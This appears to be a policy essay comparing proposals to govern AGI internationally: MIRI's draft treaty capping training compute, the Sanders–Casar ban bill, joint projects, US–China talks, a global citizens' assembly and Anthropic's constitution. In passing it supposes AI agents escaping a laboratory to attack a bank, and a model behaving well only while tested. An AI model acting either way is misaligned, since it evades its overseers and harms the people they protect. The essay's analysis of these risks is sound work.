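Congress could pass a law that binds OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek, and only Americans could vote for the people who wrote it. Four proposals would move decisions about AGI beyond a single country: a treaty against superintelligence, a joint project to build AGI, shared oversight by several governments, and a worldwide citizens' assembly. None can work unless it binds the leading developers, starts before AGI arrives and lets outsiders check that everyone complies. Critics who object that nobody consented to the risk will also ask whether a proposal gives the people in danger a say or only adds a few more decision-makers.

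### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty in 2025 that would forbid superintelligence until developers could build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft limits the number of operations in a training run, which inspectors can measure. It treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the finished model could do.

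| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, over 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| New model, under 10^22 operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 operations | Forbidden |

These limits would stop work on AGI as well. Training DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the maximum, and training today's largest models reportedly takes about a thousand times as much as the limits allow. People could keep using existing models.

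Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices in the chips might later make some of these checks possible remotely. Governments would look for undeclared chips by combining sales records, data on electricity use, whistleblower reports and intelligence.

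A cheat could stay below the limit on chips, but progress would be slow. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. Continued research would shorten that time, because the number of operations needed for a given capability has been falling each year to a third of the previous year's figure. After three more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into more capable general AI, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so inspectors could interview many of them.

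Countries that refused to join the treaty would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording could cover sabotage or even military force, so enforcing the treaty might start a war. Scher and colleagues want strict enforcement because they think one failure anywhere could be fatal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside it.

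The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto. The council approves surprise inspections, so it seems either country could block one on its own territory. But each would also watch the other with its own satellites and spies.

Most countries would have no vote on this council, at least at first. That matters less during the halt, which exposes nobody to danger from AGI, though it could deprive patients of cures AGI might have found. Having no vote matters a great deal when the council considers ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully making AI do what people want, experts agree that the methods work, and protection against misuse is strong. They don't suggest a public vote, so two governments could end up making the choice that a few companies make now.

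### The Sanders and Casar bill

A single country could act sooner. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would generally cover systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Afterward, they would need federal approval for each deployment.

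Someone who recklessly broke certain parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that a company could lose its authorisation to operate and assets connected to the violation. The bill's sponsors call this "the corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. Their early summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI. The later definition, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Regulators would have to determine when improvements across many abilities had gone too far, as TechRadar's *Bernie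 Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out. The pause would be much easier to enforce than the permanent ban because it depends mainly on counting operations.

The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders notes that in 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could not make their technology safe. Some employees want the same. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

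The bill stayed in committee. Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027, but Trump would probably veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He may have meant AI in general, because in the same speech he ordered American officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. But he also said he would not rein it in.

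Even if the bill passed, developers abroad could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues think such a pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. They also think the American government could start a pause with almost no preparation, and recommend extending it to other countries as early as possible. The bill would also make international agreements against superintelligence official American policy.

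Sanders had already proposed a cruder method in March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Officials could easily check compliance, because a building site of that size is hard to hide. But companies could go on training more capable models in the data centres they already have.

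### One joint project

Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose. Others would start a joint project sooner, so that governments build AGI together instead of racing.

CERN, Hassabis's favourite precedent, was founded in 1954. Its member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results available. Equal votes are fair to small countries, but the United States is unlikely to accept the same say over AGI as Belgium. Making all results available would be reckless if they included the weights of a dangerous model.

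Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggest another precedent in "Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance" (2025). Intelsat was an international body that built a worldwide communications satellite system. Members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began in 1964 with about 61 per cent of the votes and had a strong reason to join. The first satellite was in orbit within a year. The permanent rules, which capped each member's share of the vote at 40 per cent, took effect only in 1973. An AGI project on this pattern could start quickly, but the smaller members might not gain real influence until after the AGI had been built.

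Governments could also merge the leading Western developers into one project, probably under American control. Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively reject this option in "Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" (2024). Western companies would stop racing one another, but China might take the merger as a threat and speed up. Government protection could make the model harder to steal, though a single project would also be a more tempting target. They worry most about concentrated power, because a merger would remove the limits that companies with similar systems place on one another.

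In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, merging teams could easily fail to make the race safer. With five teams that know one another's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent. Combining them into two national teams cuts the risk to 42 per cent if enmity stays the same. If the merger doubles their enmity, the risk returns to 67 per cent and fewer people hold the power.

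A joint project that included China would have no rival left to race, but also none able to resist it, so its members would need to trust whoever ran it. No joint project can stop a company from building AGI outside it unless governments forbid that, and enforcing the ban would take many of the inspections in the MIRI draft. A joint project would also do little to secure public consent, because it would replace a few executives with a few governments, and its founders would already have decided that somebody should build AGI.

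### Oversight by several governments

Governments could instead let the companies keep building AGI and supervise them jointly. In a September 2026 CBS interview reproduced by Obsolete, Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, "to the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When she asked whether he would hand over Anthropic itself, he retreated to joint oversight by elected governments.

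Amodei's plan includes only elected governments, so it excludes China. The plan would make it harder for one president to seize control of AGI, but the race with China would continue, and he uses that race as a reason not to stop.

In September, the United States and China set up a bilateral dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before a November trip to China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were also meant to prevent misunderstandings and share methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

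Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents and, orally, to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these agreements limits what AI systems a company may train, but the warning channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war.

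These steps resemble the first stage of the MIRI plan, which begins with openness and confidence-building because the political will for a full treaty doesn't exist. The later stages look distant, since the United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and in Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

Three days after the presidents met, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He asked the whole industry to change course. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang didn't say Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated with China to make the halt international.

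### A global citizens' assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, would rather let ordinary people decide how fast frontier AI advances. Their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments.

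Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and leaves only after losing faith in the others. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. If this is right, the racers need reasons to trust one another more than they need a world government.

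A hypothetical example shows how much trust a shared slowdown requires. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to each developer if all of them do it and 0 if anyone else races, while racing is worth 2 whatever the others do. A developer with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. With four rivals, each independently 80 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is only 41 per cent, so the developer should race. If better information raised each rival's likelihood to 90 per cent, that chance would be 66 per cent and the developer should slow down.

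Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators embedded in a company could do some of the checking, but a rival government has little reason to believe people the company invited, who judge it by its own standards. A citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments is meant to be more credible.

Their argument doesn't work on anyone who would rather race even if everyone else slowed down. A government that thinks the danger is small may gain most by doing so. It is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the others do, and only a penalty or a change of mind would stop it. Trump's remarks at the United Nations suggest that he sees the race this way. Altman and Amodei, who both say they want to pace the frontier, may be in a stag hunt, in which each does best by slowing down if the others do too.

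Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lottery, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population in age, sex and education. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change picked 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and recruited members near them. This way, a villager in Namibia would have about the same chance of a seat as an executive in San Francisco. A lottery also makes it hard for companies to fill the assembly with their supporters. They could still influence it through the people who fund it, write its questions or choose its expert witnesses, especially since the developers hold much of the evidence.

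Giving a global assembly any power is harder. National assemblies depend on governments to act on their advice. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government and parliament weakened many of them. The 2021 Global Assembly had no government behind it and could only publish a declaration. An assembly on AGI could probably reach a verdict within a year, but it could bind OpenAI or DeepSeek only if the US and Chinese governments enforced that verdict.

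An assembly comes closer than the other proposals to answering the objection from consent. Everyone at risk has some chance of taking part, and members have weeks to study the subject, unlike people who answer a poll. But a few hundred people can't consent on behalf of eight billion. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens have no good reason to defer blindly to a randomly chosen group, because after so much study its members may no longer think like everyone else. Putting the assembly's verdict to a referendum would meet her objection in countries that hold free votes. Lovely asked Amodei whether he thought any public would approve recursive self-improvement in an assembly or a referendum, and had received no answer when he published the question.

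### Consultations that companies run

Lovely dismissed Anthropic's 2023 consultation, which used a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans, as little more than market research. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained on the company's own. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half, and the public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The public's model showed less bias on nine measures and did equally well at language and reasoning. Yet the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment.

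Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, concludes that public participation works and that Anthropic ignored it. The experiment shows that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. The claim that Anthropic ignored the results is less certain, because its staff could have learned from them without citing them.

More importantly, Abiri argues that transparency is different from democratic authority. By publishing its constitution, Anthropic told people what it intended but gave them no power to change the document. He thinks such a thorough document may even make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. Amodei said on a podcast in February that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution, though he wouldn't involve them now because legislatures are so slow.

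Abiri also describes a case in which the constitution gave no protection. Anthropic doesn't necessarily train its models for the American military on that constitution. When the Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic relied on its contract to refuse fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri credits the company for resisting, but thinks legislatures and treaties should settle such matters so that they don't depend on one chief executive's courage.

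His own proposal, "Public Constitutional AI", would have citizens help draft the principles. Public bodies might then interpret them in particular cases, and the law might require frontier developers to train their models accordingly, which would make the proposal much stronger than a consultation. Inspectors could test a model against the principles, although a capable model might behave well only during the test. But even a constitution with full democratic authority would govern only how AI behaves, while the people who object to the risk also want a say in whether companies build AGI.

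### Combining the options

| Option | Can it bind the leading developers? | Is it fast enough? | Can outsiders check compliance? | Does it answer the objection from consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes, if the US and China enforce it | Probably not | Mostly, by tracking chips | Partly, but two governments decide when to end the halt |
| Sanders and Casar bill | American ones only | Yes, once Congress passes it | The pause, yes; the permanent ban is harder | For American voters only |
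| Joint project | Only if governments forbid rival projects | Possibly | Member governments could | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | It has already begun | It sets no limits to check | No |
| Global assembly | Only if governments enforce its verdict | Possibly | Only with separate inspectors | More than the others, though most people take no part |
| Company consultation | No | Yes | Only if the company allows it | No |
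| Public Constitutional AI | Yes, with a law behind it | Probably not | Partly, by testing models | Only on how AI behaves |

Governments could use several of these options in turn, because they work at different speeds. An American pause could begin first, giving diplomats perhaps six months, on MIRI's estimate, to agree on chip inspections with China before Chinese companies caught up. A citizens' assembly could meet during those months. If the two governments promised in advance not to end the halt without the assembly's approval, they would add the public decision that the MIRI draft leaves out.

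Both governments would have to keep that promise under pressure, as Anthropic had to keep its promise to pause. The sequence also has to begin with an American pause, which Trump opposes. Without one, negotiators would have to persuade China to accept limits that American companies could still ignore.
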